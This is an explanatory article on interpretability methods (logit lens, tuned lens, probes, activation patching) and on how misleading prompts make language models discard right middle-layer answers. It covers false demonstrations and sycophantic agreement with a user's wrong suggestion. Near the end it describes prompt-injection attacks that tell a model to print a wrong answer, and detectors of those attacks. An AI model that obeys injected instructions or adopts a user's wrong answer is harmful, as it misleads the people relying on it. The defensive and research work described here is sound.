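# When language models reach the right answer in middle layers and give a wrong one

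## How can an answer be read from the middle of a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, and a separate procedure picks one. Nearly all such models are transformers, which compute these probabilities in a series of similar steps called layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, can stop the series partway and read off a provisional answer. With some prompts, the provisional answer is right and the final one is wrong. These prompts often contain something misleading, such as worked examples with false labels or a user's mistaken opinion.

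Whether it is fair to say that the model knew the right answer but gave a wrong one depends a good deal on how the researchers read its middle layers and whether they also intervened in the computation or only observed it.

### The parts of a transformer

The words and fragments in a model's vocabulary are its tokens. A transformer first turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer then adds something to the vector at every token position. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as simply the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. With h_l for the residual stream after layer l, the update that *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) gives is

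h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l comes from the layer's attention heads and m_l from its MLP (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one. The heads of a layer work in parallel and their outputs add up. The MLP transforms the vector at one position and uses nothing from the others. So a false example or a wrong opinion earlier in the prompt can reach the position where the answer appears only through attention heads, though MLPs may well amplify it once it is there.

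After the last layer, the model normalises the vector to a standard scale (LayerNorm) and multiplies it by a fixed "unembedding" matrix, W_U. This gives one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum.

Information that a layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it, as Elhage and colleagues point out. They saw hints that some heads and MLP neurons do this by adding the negative of what is already present. So if the right answer appears in the middle layers and the model still gives a wrong one, something later in the model must have outweighed or canceled the right answer.

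### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Since every layer adds to the same vector, nothing prevents a researcher from applying the model's final step too early. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 in 2020 and called it the logit lens. The distributions from successive layers converged more or less steadily on the final answer, according to the summary that Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, give of the finding. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, write the method as

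logits at layer l = W_U · LayerNorm(h_l)

taken at the last position of the prompt. This is the model's own output formula with a middle-layer vector in place of the final one, so it needs no training. It amounts to setting the contributions of all later layers to zero. *What do your logits know?* (2026) puts it similarly: the reading is the model's prediction on the assumption that nothing more enters the residual stream. In reality a great deal more enters it, and ordinary training never rewarded the middle-layer vectors for making sense under W_U. That they often do make sense is an empirical finding about particular models.

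For a question with a few fixed answers, researchers usually compare only the logits of those answers. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) track one such difference across layers in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, a study of models that go along with a suggested answer. They take the logit of the answer the model picks without the suggestion and subtract the logit of the answer it picks with it. A positive value means that the layer's reading still favours the answer picked without the suggestion. That answer can itself be wrong, so a positive value doesn't show that the reading favours the correct answer.

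Zero is a rather arbitrary stand-in for the missing layers. If the later layers tend to add some fixed vector whatever the prompt, the logit lens leaves it out, and the same feature may also sit in different coordinates at different depths. Belrose and colleagues therefore insert a small learned correction for each layer:

TunedLens_l(h_l) = LogitLens(A_l h_l + b_l)

The vector b_l makes up for what the later layers add on average. The matrix A_l re-expresses the vector of layer l in the coordinates that the final step expects. (A matrix multiplication followed by an addition is an affine map.) The model itself stays frozen. Training adjusts only A_l and b_l, on ordinary text, so as to minimise

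E[ KL( final output distribution ‖ TunedLens_l distribution ) ]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and E is the average over the text.

A tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, not the correct answer. Belrose and colleagues present this as a safeguard, because training then doesn't reward the lens for learning anything beyond what the model has learned. This is valuable for studying misleading prompts, since a correct reading in layer 16 is hard to attribute to the lens having learned the subject itself. The drawback is that the lens predicts the final output from how the later layers usually behave on ordinary text, and those layers may behave unusually on a misleading prompt.

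Feng and colleagues trained a separate tuned lens for each of three open models (Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-IT). A fine-tuned model does not always need a new lens. Belrose and colleagues applied a lens trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, and the divergence from the final output rose by at most 0.3 bits per byte. It is therefore feasible to use the same lens to compare a model before and after fine-tuning.

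A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, computes its correction instead of training it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines each layer's matrix by measuring how a small change at that layer alters the final layer, at the same position and all later ones, and averaging the result over a thousand prompts. The lens therefore lists words that the current state disposes the model to produce now or later, which is not quite the same as a provisional next token. All of these lenses have faults, which are serious in some models.

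### A right answer outweighed

This invented example leaves out normalisation and every component of the model except one late attention head. A question has two possible labels, and the prompt contains something that favours the wrong one.

| | Right label | Wrong label | Difference | Probability of right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logits after layer 16 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| Added by a later head | 0.2 | 1.9 | −1.7 | |
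| Logits at the output | 2.2 | 2.9 | −0.7 | 0.33 |

The first probability is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0), or 0.73, and the same formula with 2.2 and 2.9 gives the last, 0.33. The right label is more probable under a logit lens at layer 16, but the wrong one is more probable at the output. The earlier contribution of 2.0 is still in the sum. The late head added a little to the right label's total, but the wrong label received much more.

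If the head had instead subtracted 1.7 from the right label's logit and left the wrong one alone, the logits would be 0.3 and 1.0, and the right label's probability would again be 0.33. So the output probability can be the same whether the head outweighs the right answer or cancels it. Researchers can look more closely with direct logit attribution, in which they multiply the output of a single head or layer by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens' logits it raised or lowered. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes this method as an extension of the logit lens to single components. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the same recipe for whole layers.

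Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the output unchanged. So if we compare only the logits of the right and wrong labels, we can't tell whether the wrong one rose or the right one fell. Distinguishing these requires the logits for the rest of the vocabulary, or the residual stream itself.

Probabilities also mislead because the effect of a change in logits depends on the starting probability. If the right label had led by 5.0 after layer 16, the same head would have moved its probability only from 0.99 to 0.96, a change that is easy to miss. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40. A plot in which the right answer's probability collapses at one layer may show a component that changed the logits no more than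 its neighbours did, but acted when the two answers were close.

The example leaves out normalisation, which rescales the whole sum, so in a real model each addition also slightly changes the weight of everything else. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) checked how this affects logit-lens results. Its results for GPT-2 matched those of a method that avoids the problem, except in magnitude.

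### Probes, and where "overthinking" comes from

A lens gives its reading in the model's own vocabulary. A probe is a separate classifier that researchers train to read one chosen fact from the internal activations. The probes in *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) are a typical case, a logistic regression at each layer:

P(label | h_l) = σ(w_l · h_l + b_l)

Here w_l is a learned list of weights, b_l is a learned constant, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The Bau Lab points out in its interpretability course notes that a probe requires a predefined set of labels, which a lens does not need.

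If a probe is trained with right answers as labels, it will find whatever trace in the activations predicts them, whether or not any later layer uses that trace. A successful probe therefore shows only that the information can be decoded. The subtitle of *Interpretability without actionability* reports near-perfect internal representations alongside errors that mechanistic methods could not correct.

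The first researchers to describe networks passing through a right answer on the way to a wrong one studied image classifiers, using something close to probes. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, attached six small internal classifiers to each network, at points between roughly 15% and 90% of its total computation. In one version of the experiment, they froze the original network and trained only the internal classifiers, on the correct labels. A network with internal classifiers can make an "early exit", which means it stops as soon as one of them is confident enough and returns that classifier's prediction.

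They define overthinking as any case where an internal classifier gets an image right, even if the final layer does too and the only harm is wasted computation. They call the effect destructive when the final prediction is wrong. On a task with 200 classes, VGG-16, a standard image network, classified 59% of the test images correctly, but at least one of its seven predictions was correct for 75% of the test images. Across their experiments, the destructive effect accounted for up to half of a network's errors.

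Those figures somewhat overstate how well the middle layers perform. Counting an image as solved if any of seven predictions is right amounts to choosing the layer after seeing the correct answer, and some of the advantage of seven predictions over one is luck. When Kaya and colleagues chose the exit by confidence alone, the frozen VGG-16 reached at most 60.4% accuracy, compared with 58.6% without early exits. This method missed most of the apparent 16-point gain, partly because the correct internal predictions in these cases had low confidence.

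In another experiment, they used a network with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that made it label almost any image "dog" when a small white square appeared in the corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final layer 12%. The right answer was plainly decodable until late in the network. This result does not depend on hindsight, because it compares fixed layers. Early exits brought accuracy on these images back up to 84%.

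Halawi and colleagues borrowed the word "overthinking" for language models whose prompts contain false examples, and they read the middle layers' answers with the logit lens instead of trained classifiers. They use the word more narrowly, to mean that a middle layer's answers are more accurate, on average across questions, than the final ones. If accuracy is ten percentage points higher at layer 16 than at the output, at least ten questions in every hundred must have gone from right to wrong. More may have done so, offset by an equal number that went from wrong to right.

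### Activation patching and ablation

Lenses and probes do not change the computation, so to find out how an internal state affects the output, researchers have to change that state, usually by activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the method with two prompts, "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites one activation, such as the output of a single MLP, with its saved value. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP carries information about which landmark the prompt names. The prompts differ only in the landmark, so the shift cannot come from the grammar or the language. The researcher then repeats the procedure for the next component.

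For misleading prompts, the natural pair of runs is one with the misleading content and one without it. The direction of copying between them matters. If copying a state from the clean run into the misled run brings the right answer back, that state was sufficient to restore it. If copying a state from the misled run into the clean run breaks the right answer, the clean version of that state was necessary. Neither result implies the other. Suppose two heads each copy enough false content to make the answer wrong. Restoring the clean state of one head in the misled run doesn't fix the answer, because the other head still copies false content. A researcher who tried only this direction would conclude that neither head mattered. Copying either head's misled state into the clean run would break the right answer and show that the head matters.

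Interventions on a misled model are especially easy to misread. The model gives the wrong answer a high probability, so almost any damage to it will push the output towards even odds and look like a partial recovery. In the invented example, damaging the model until the two labels were equally likely would raise the right label's probability from 0.33 to 0.50 without restoring anything. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends control patches with unrelated states and describes patching as strongest when combined with ablation.

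Papers use "patching" to mean different things. In *Interpretability without actionability*, it means adding a fixed correction vector to the residual stream. *MicroLens* (2026) follows the more common usage, in which adding a direction is called steering and patching means swapping in a value from another prompt. Because these are different operations, a case where steering doesn't correct a model's errors is little evidence of what a swap would have done.

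Ablation removes a component's contribution to see what the model can no longer do. Researchers set the output of an attention head or an MLP to zero, or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly more principled, since nothing is special about zero. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for such experiments, cautions that zeroing puts a model into states outside its normal range. Halawi and colleagues used zeroing to compare how much of the false examples' influence late attention heads and late MLPs carry.

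Ablating the late head in the invented example returns the logits to 2.0 and 1.0, and the right label's probability to 0.73. In a real model the recovery might be smaller, because other heads sometimes take over part of an important head's work when researchers disable it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the other heads made up about 0.7 of the lost contribution. At that rate, they would restore 1.19 of the late head's 1.7 in favour of the wrong label. The right label's probability would then be 0.45, so the model would still give the wrong answer.

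## What happens inside the model when the examples in its prompt are wrong?

A language model can learn a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, called demonstrations. If the labels on the demonstrations are wrong, the model tends to give wrong labels too. Halawi and colleagues conjectured that the right answer is still present somewhere in the network when this happens, and they searched for it layer by layer. They presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The models they tested are now old, and the largest had 20 billion parameters, but later researchers still use the study's vocabulary and basic design.

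### Forty wrong examples

The researchers used 14 text-classification datasets, which cover sentiment, hate speech, paraphrases, logical inference and news topics. They added a toy dataset, Unnatural, in which the model sorts objects into plants or vegetables, sports, and animals. A short misleading prompt of this type looks like this:

```
onions: sport
hockey: animal
horse: plant/vegetable
garlic: sport
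beet:
```

The wrong labels follow a pattern, with every vegetable labeled "sport", every sport labeled "animal", and every animal labeled "plant/vegetable". The right answer for "beet" is "plant/vegetable", but the answer that continues the pattern is "sport". Halawi and colleagues call these permuted labels because they applied one cyclic permutation to the whole prompt, drawing a new one for each prompt. They also used two milder versions, one in which half of the demonstrations kept their right labels and one in which every label was random.

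The experiments covered 11 models: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX-20B, four Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B, and instruction-tuned versions of the first three. The prompts held up to 40 demonstrations, or 20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts less text. The researchers sampled 1,000 prompts for each model and dataset.

Models often favour one label whatever the input, so the researchers report a calibrated accuracy. On a task with two labels, an answer counts as right if the correct label's probability is above its median over the dataset. Suppose "Negative" has a median probability of 0.2, and a negative review raises it to 0.3. Calibrated accuracy counts this as right, although the model would output "Positive". With k labels, the threshold is the (k−1)/k quantile instead of the median. A "right answer" at layer 16 therefore need not be the label with the highest score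 there. Without calibration, the early readings were noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline, though the middle layers of GPT-J still beat the output on most datasets.

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. The gap was 0.15 for random labels and 0.12 for half-correct ones. Tasks with more than two labels can show whether wrong labels lower accuracy just by confusing the model. On these tasks, GPT-J chose the permuted label about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as it did with none, so it was picking up the pattern. Arguably, it followed its examples correctly, but the accuracy figures count such answers as errors.

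### Where the accuracy goes

Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens to every layer. In the early layers, accuracy is about the same whether the demonstrations are right or wrong. The two accuracies diverge at the "critical layer", which they define as the layer where the gap first reaches half its final value. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, this point falls between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, it ranges from layer 13 to layer 17. After the critical layer, accuracy keeps rising with correct labels and falls with permuted ones.

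To find out which later components do the damage, they removed either everything after a chosen layer, or only the attention heads after it, or only the MLPs. These are the average calibrated accuracies over the 14 datasets, in percent, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

| Model (last layer left intact) | Labels | Full model | No late layers | No late heads | No late MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
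| GPT-J (16) | Permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| | Right | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL (30) | Permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| | Right | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (32) | Permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| | Right | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

The 47.7% is the logit lens's reading at layer 16, so on its own it could be a quirk of the lens. The 47.6% is stronger evidence because the late MLPs still processed the vector and the model produced its output normally, only without late attention. The late heads seem to do most of the harm in GPT-J, and they contribute surprisingly little when the labels are right, since removing them then lowers accuracy by one point.

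Under permuted labels, the full GPT-J scores about 37% on average, almost exactly what random guessing would score given the number of labels in each dataset. The intervention raised that score by ten points, whereas merely damaging the model and pushing its answers towards chance would have left it about the same.

The effect is much weaker in the other two models. GPT2-XL gains 2.7 points when its late layers are removed and 4.1 when only the late heads are removed. If the two accuracies are treated as independent samples, the first gain is within the noise and the second is borderline. GPT-NeoX gains 0.9 points in one case and loses 0.7 in the other, and both changes are too small to mean much. Only GPT-J shows a clear effect in this table, so people who cite the paper for "language models" in general are relying heavily on that one model.

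The same table gives a rough estimate of how much of GPT-J's gap comes from right answers being replaced rather than never forming. At the output, accuracy is 28.1 points lower with permuted labels than with right ones, and 16.3 points of that gap are already present at layer 16. After that layer, accuracy falls by 10.3 points with permuted labels and rises by 1.5 with right ones, which accounts for the rest. Only the 10.3 points are a net loss of answers that were right at layer 16. Some right answers may have formed and been lost before then, but the averages show no sign of it. The larger part of the gap could be explained by right demonstrations helping the model find answers that it would not have found with wrong ones. In GPT-NeoX, 16.1 points of the 16.5-point gap are already present at layer 32.

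Early stopping looks better when judged by the number of datasets on which it wins. Stopping GPT-J at layer 16 beat running the whole model on all but one of the datasets, and stopping Llama-2-7B at layer 19 won on every one. The Llama result also counts against the suspicion that the effect comes from too little training, because Llama-2-7B had far more training for its size. For four of the other models, though, stopping early won on only 11 of 16 datasets (the 14, the toy task and a variant described below). If each dataset were a coin flip, 11 or more wins would happen about one time in ten. The stopping layer also varies between the paper's analyses, from 30 to 36 for GPT2-XL and from 32 to 27 for GPT-NeoX. If the researchers picked these layers after looking at the curves, some of the wins come from hindsight, as they did for the image classifiers of Kaya and colleagues.

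### False induction heads

The researchers next looked for the attention heads that bring labels from earlier examples to the position of the answer. They started with the induction head, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. If a text contains A followed by B and then A again, an induction head attends to the B and raises the probability that B comes next. In a prompt of demonstrations, the final input is nearly always new, so the head would have to match similar inputs instead of identical ones. For "beet", it would have to find the labels that followed other vegetables.

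Halawi and colleagues propose that false induction heads have three properties. They attend to the labels of earlier demonstrations, they favour labels that followed inputs of the same class, and they make those labels more probable. A prefix-matching score covers the first two:

PM = (attention to labels after same-class inputs) − (attention to labels after other inputs) / (number of labels − 1)

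Attention here means the weights, which add up to 1, that the head gives to earlier positions when it is at the position of the new input. The first term is the total weight on labels that followed inputs of the same class as the new input, such as the "sport" after "onions" and "garlic". The second is the total weight on all the other labels, divided by the number of other classes. Without that division, a head with no preference would get a negative score just because there are more of the other labels.

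In a prompt with nine demonstrations, three from each class, a head that spreads 0.9 of its attention evenly over the nine labels puts 0.3 on the vegetables' labels and 0.6 on the rest, so it scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0. A head that ignores the labels also scores 0. A head with 0.8 on the vegetables' labels and 0.1 on the rest scores 0.8 − 0.1/2 = 0.75. The formula doesn't depend on whether the labels are true, so "false" describes the prompt more than the head. The same attention pattern would presumably fetch correct labels from a prompt that had them.

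The heads' scores are low in early layers and rise around the layers where the accuracy gap appears. To test whether the heads cause the gap, the researchers set the outputs of GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads, about 1% of the total, to zero. They had chosen these heads using only the toy dataset. On the 14 real datasets, the gap between right and permuted labels shrank by an average of 38.9%, while accuracy with right labels fell by 1.3 points. Zeroing five random heads instead barely reduced the gap.

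In the table above, removing every head after layer 16 cuts the gap by 40%, from 28.1 points to 16.9, which is close to the 38.9% cut from removing only a handful of heads. The two percentages are averages of slightly different kinds, but they suggest that those few heads have nearly as much effect as all the late attention heads together. Well over half of the gap remains either way. On the toy dataset, removing 15, 35 or 75 heads helped further.

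The result was weaker for the other misleading prompts. Removing the chosen heads shrank the gap by 31.5% with random labels and by 15.1% with half-correct ones. Removing random heads widened it by an average of 18.7% and 16.5% in these settings, which makes the chosen heads look better by comparison. But most of that widening comes from one dataset on which the gap more than tripled, and percentage changes are unstable when the initial gap is small.

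The researchers tested the third property, promoting the labels, separately on the toy dataset. They used direct logit attribution, normalising each head's output on its own, to compare how much the head added to the logits of the permuted and right labels. The five heads favoured the permuted label by an average of 6.5, compared with −0.04 for 100 random sets of five heads (standard deviation 0.41). This is strong evidence that the five heads favour the permuted label, but weaker evidence of how much, because normalising each head's output on its own rescales it without regard to its real share of the residual stream.

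Halawi and colleagues suggest two reasons why so much of the gap remains. They may have missed other components that contribute to it, and zeroing the heads instead of averaging them may itself have done damage.

### Labels that mean nothing

A model that sees 40 permuted labels might treat the label words as arbitrary codes, in which case it would never have had the right answer. To test this, Halawi and colleagues took SST-2, a set of film reviews, and replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B". Their convention is that "A" means positive, and the permuted prompts reverse it. The model has no basis for preferring either letter before it reads the examples, and it cannot learn the convention from a prompt that reverses it.

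Accuracy still fell in the later layers, so by the paper's definition the model was overthinking. But no early exit beat chance, whereas early exits had done so with the original labels. The researchers conclude that the truth of the labels matters, and that the model does not treat permuted prompts as just a relabelling exercise. The comparison supports this, at least for one dataset. It also shows that falling accuracy alone is poor evidence that later layers overrode a right answer. With "A" and "B" as labels, the late layers were only working out what the examples meant by the letters, but this lowered the measured accuracy. Showing that the model lost a right answer also requires a middle layer that does better than chance.

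The prompt formats for SST-2 provide similar evidence. Of the 15 tested, ten showed accuracy rising and then falling under wrong labels, and all ten used "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad". Four showed no rise, and these used "yes" and "no", "true" and "false", or 0 and 5 stars. The remaining format did badly even with correct demonstrations. The middle layers may favour a word that fits the review, such as "good" for a kind one, whereas "yes" fits nothing until the model has combined it with the question. If so, word association accounts for some of the correct answers in the middle layers. It can't be the whole explanation, because several of the other datasets also use "true" and "false" or "yes" and "no", and GPT-J did better at layer 16 on all but one.

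Late layers can lower accuracy even when every demonstration is labeled correctly. According to the paper, stopping at the critical layer then improved accuracy on a majority of datasets for every model. The text also reports a net benefit for GPT2-XL from removing late layers or late heads, but the averages in the table above are very slightly lower after the removal. The researchers suspect a mismatch between what pretraining rewards and what classification requires. The average gain with correct labels is at most half a point, so it doesn't explain GPT-J's ten-point gain with wrong labels.

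The prompts may also be unrealistic, since few people write 40 examples with one consistent error. Halawi and colleagues reply that human errors are often systematic, as when a beginner uses the wrong method name throughout a program.

### Repeating the experiment

The logit lens gives poor readings for some model families, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, so Belrose and colleagues used the tuned lens to repeat the experiment on those models. Their published curves are for SICK, a dataset where the model answers "true", "false" or "not sure" to whether one sentence follows from another. When the demonstrations were wrong, the calibrated accuracy of BLOOM 560M, GPT-Neo 1.3B and GPT-Neo 2.7B peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer, then fell to chance by the output.

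This makes it less likely that overthinking is a by-product of the logit lens, since a lens fitted to the model's own output gave better answers than that output. However, the middle layers peaked only 7 to 12 points above the 0.33 expected from guessing among three labels. A model that always followed the permuted labels would score zero on this task, but the final layers scored a third, so the right answers were not simply replaced by the labels from the examples.

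Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, report the same effect in slightly newer models. They tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a version of each with extra training for early exits on eight classification tasks. Their system stops at the first layer where the most probable label passes a confidence threshold. When the demonstrations were wrong, it beat the full model on most datasets over a wide range of thresholds. This is better evidence than a comparison at one hand-picked layer, because the method doesn't depend on knowing in advance which layer will be right. At some thresholds, the system also kept nearly all the benefit of correct demonstrations.

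Two design choices by Wynn and colleagues complicate the idea that a model gets the right answer early and then loses it. They forbid exits in the first half of the layers, where the models were often confident and wrong. And if no layer is confident enough, the system discards the examples and answers without them. Models are often quite good at these tasks without examples, so a middle layer may do well under wrong examples mainly because the examples have not yet had much effect.

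Nobody seems to have repeated the full layer-by-layer experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The closest work is *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026), which studies a related kind of bad prompt. All eight demonstrations carry the same label, whatever they describe. For example, they might all be labelled "cat" while the test item describes a dog. Liu included Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, but looked inside only two older and smaller ones, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B.

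When every example in the prompt had the same label, six models with up to 8 billion parameters scored between 0% and 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the same prompts had balanced labels. Qwen3-8B got 42% right when seven of the eight labels were "cat", and none when all eight were. Such a prompt is easier to produce by accident than one with 40 permuted labels. For instance, a search system might fill it with examples that all happen to belong to one class.

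In Llama-3.2-1B, the logit lens shows the right answer on nearly 100% of items at layers 9 to 11 and on none by layer 14. Liu calls this encoding followed by overriding. But every test item describes a dog, and accuracy is the share of items on which "dog" scores higher than "cat", so a middle layer that preferred "dog" for every description would also reach 100%. Liu responds that the prompts with balanced labels use the same lens and the same word, so any bias in the lens affects both kinds of prompt. That supports the comparison between them, but it doesn't show that the 100% reflects knowledge of the animal. With balanced labels, accuracy also falls, from about 100% to 49%, so about half of the collapse occurs without any misleading pattern.

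Patching gives firmer results. For each test item in Pythia-1B, Liu copied the attention outputs of layers 7, 10 and 11 from a run with balanced labels into the misled run. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, compared with 0.443 in the balanced run. Copying the MLP outputs had almost no effect. In Llama-3.2-1B, patching five of the 16 layers recovered 89% of the difference. These results agree with the GPT-J finding that attention carries the effect, and they also show that a few layers account for most of it.

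Liu also argues that false induction heads can't be the explanation. In another test, the eight labels were nonsense words drawn from "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". There was no single label to copy, yet the models put 42% to 67% of the probability on the five nonsense words together and less than 0.2% on "dog". This rules out a head that finds the one label belonging to the right class, because these labels have nothing to do with class. But copying is still possible, since a head that attends to every label position at once would copy a mixture of the five words. Liu accepts that a generalised induction mechanism fits the data.

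### Examples with nothing to copy

A model can't copy the answer that fits the examples if that answer never appears in them. Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) built such a case in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, using sums that are always one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, followed by 3+3. They tested six models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and made sure that no example contained the answer to the last sum. All six models picked up the rule to some extent, and more examples always helped. Llama-3-8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

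Ye and colleagues traced the extra 1 in Gemma-2-9B to a chain of attention heads. At each example's answer, one group of heads attends to the preceding equals sign, where the model was about to produce the ordinary sum. They hypothesize that these heads register the difference between that sum and the answer given in the example. At the final equals sign, a second group in later layers retrieves this difference and applies it to the new sum. This mechanism resembles an induction head, except that it carries over an operation instead of a word.

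Ye and colleagues then replaced the outputs of six heads in the second group with the outputs of the same heads on ordinary sums. Before the swap, the model followed the off-by-one rule in 86% of cases. Afterwards, it gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference. They call this ablation, but in the terms used here it is patching from a clean run into a misled one. The swapped-in outputs may themselves have pushed the model towards the ordinary sum. Even so, because the right answer returned in every case, the rest of the network was probably still computing it when the examples were wrong.

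When the researchers added each head's output to a neutral prompt whose answer was some digit x, one head raised the logit of x+1, another lowered that of x−1, another raised those of all the digits above x, and another lowered that of x itself. The right answer therefore seems to be lost in two ways at once, because the last head suppresses it directly and the first outweighs it by raising x+1.

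Ye and colleagues also tested the same six heads on multiple-choice questions where the examples always gave the letter after the right one (B for A, C for B), a setup similar to permuted labels. Swapping the heads' outputs again restored many of the right answers, but some shifted answers remained. A model given permuted labels could therefore either copy the label that followed similar inputs or find the right label and then shift it. The right answer would have to form first only in the second case.

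### Detecting an injected instruction

Wrong examples are one way to mislead a model through its prompt. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in the text, typically telling the model to ignore everything else. Belrose and colleagues reasoned that if misleading content disturbs the sequence of readings from layer to layer, the disturbance could be used to detect the attack.

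They ran Pythia 12B on nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they used the tuned lens to estimate the log probability of each possible answer at every layer, and joined these numbers into one list. They then fitted standard outlier detectors using only the lists from prompts without the added instruction. The table gives the results for one detector, the local outlier factor, which flags points that lie in emptier regions than their neighbours do. The score is the AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random prompt with the instruction as more unusual than a random prompt without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

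| Task | Accuracy, normal → attacked | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Single-layer baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 67.1% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QNLI | 54.3% → 0.0% | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| QQP | 60.7% → 6.5% | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 82.9% → 49.1% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.5% → 24.7% | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.8% → 31.7% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
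| MC TACO | 0.40 → 0.06 (F1 score) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| SciQ | 95.5% → 62.6% | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The tuned lens detects the attack perfectly on five tasks and moderately well on the other four. The baseline measures how far the middle layer's activations are from those of normal prompts, without decoding any answer. It does as well as the tuned lens or better on every task except ARC-Challenge.

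This is useful as a detector, but it provides little evidence about overriding. The lists include the last layers, where the attacked model already favours the wrong answer, and on several tasks that alone might make the lists look unusual, even if the readings were never right at any layer. A preliminary test is more relevant. Halawi and colleagues put an injected instruction into the prompts of GPT-NeoX on eight tasks. Stopping at layer 20 gave better answers than running the whole model, and sometimes better answers than the model gave with no demonstrations. When its demonstrations were wrong, the same model showed almost no benefit from early exit, on average.

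## Does a middle-layer reading show what the model has worked out?

In much of the evidence from false examples, a lens finds the right answer at a middle layer more often than the model gives it at the output. This can happen even if the model never formed a right answer and then replaced it. Each of the several possible reasons needs a different check.

### Averages and single questions

Suppose the lens reading is right on 48 of 100 questions midway through the model and the output is right on 37, which is close to GPT-J's accuracy with permuted labels. These totals could mean that 11 questions went from right to wrong and none went from wrong to right, that 48 went from right to wrong and 37 from wrong to right, or anything in between.

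| | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right | Right both times | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 11 | 0 | 37 | 0.001 |
| Middle reading and output unrelated | 30 | 19 | 18 | 0.15 |
| No overlap | 48 | 37 | 0 | 0.28 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test, which ignores the questions whose result did not change and gives the probability that a fair coin would split the others at least this unevenly. The same 11-point fall is strong evidence of a real loss in the first row and weak evidence in the other two. In the second row, a question answered correctly at the middle layer is no more likely than any other to be answered correctly at the end. It would be odd to say that the model had those 30 answers and lost them, since the middle-layer reading had no bearing on its output.

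Researchers already have a reading for every question, so publishing these counts would take almost no extra work. However, calibrated accuracy makes the counts harder to interpret because it compares each answer with the median for the dataset. If researchers recompute that median at every layer, a question can go from right to wrong just because the readings for other questions changed.

Feng and colleagues published a split of this kind for whole answers, though not for layers. They separated the questions that a model got right without a hint from those it got wrong. When Llama-3.1-8B answered without reasoning first, it adopted a user's wrong suggestion on 51% of the questions it had got right and 73% of those it had got wrong. A single overall rate would have overstated how often the suggestion replaced a right answer, because the second group had no right answers to replace.

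### Choosing the layer afterwards

Counting a question as solved if the right option ranks first at any layer inflates the score, because each extra layer is another chance to be right by luck. With four options, a single random guess is right 25% of the time, but at least one of four independent guesses is right 1 − 0.75^4 = 68% of the time. With two options, the figure for four guesses is 94%. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so their readings are far from independent. The real inflation is therefore probably smaller, and it has to be measured in each case.

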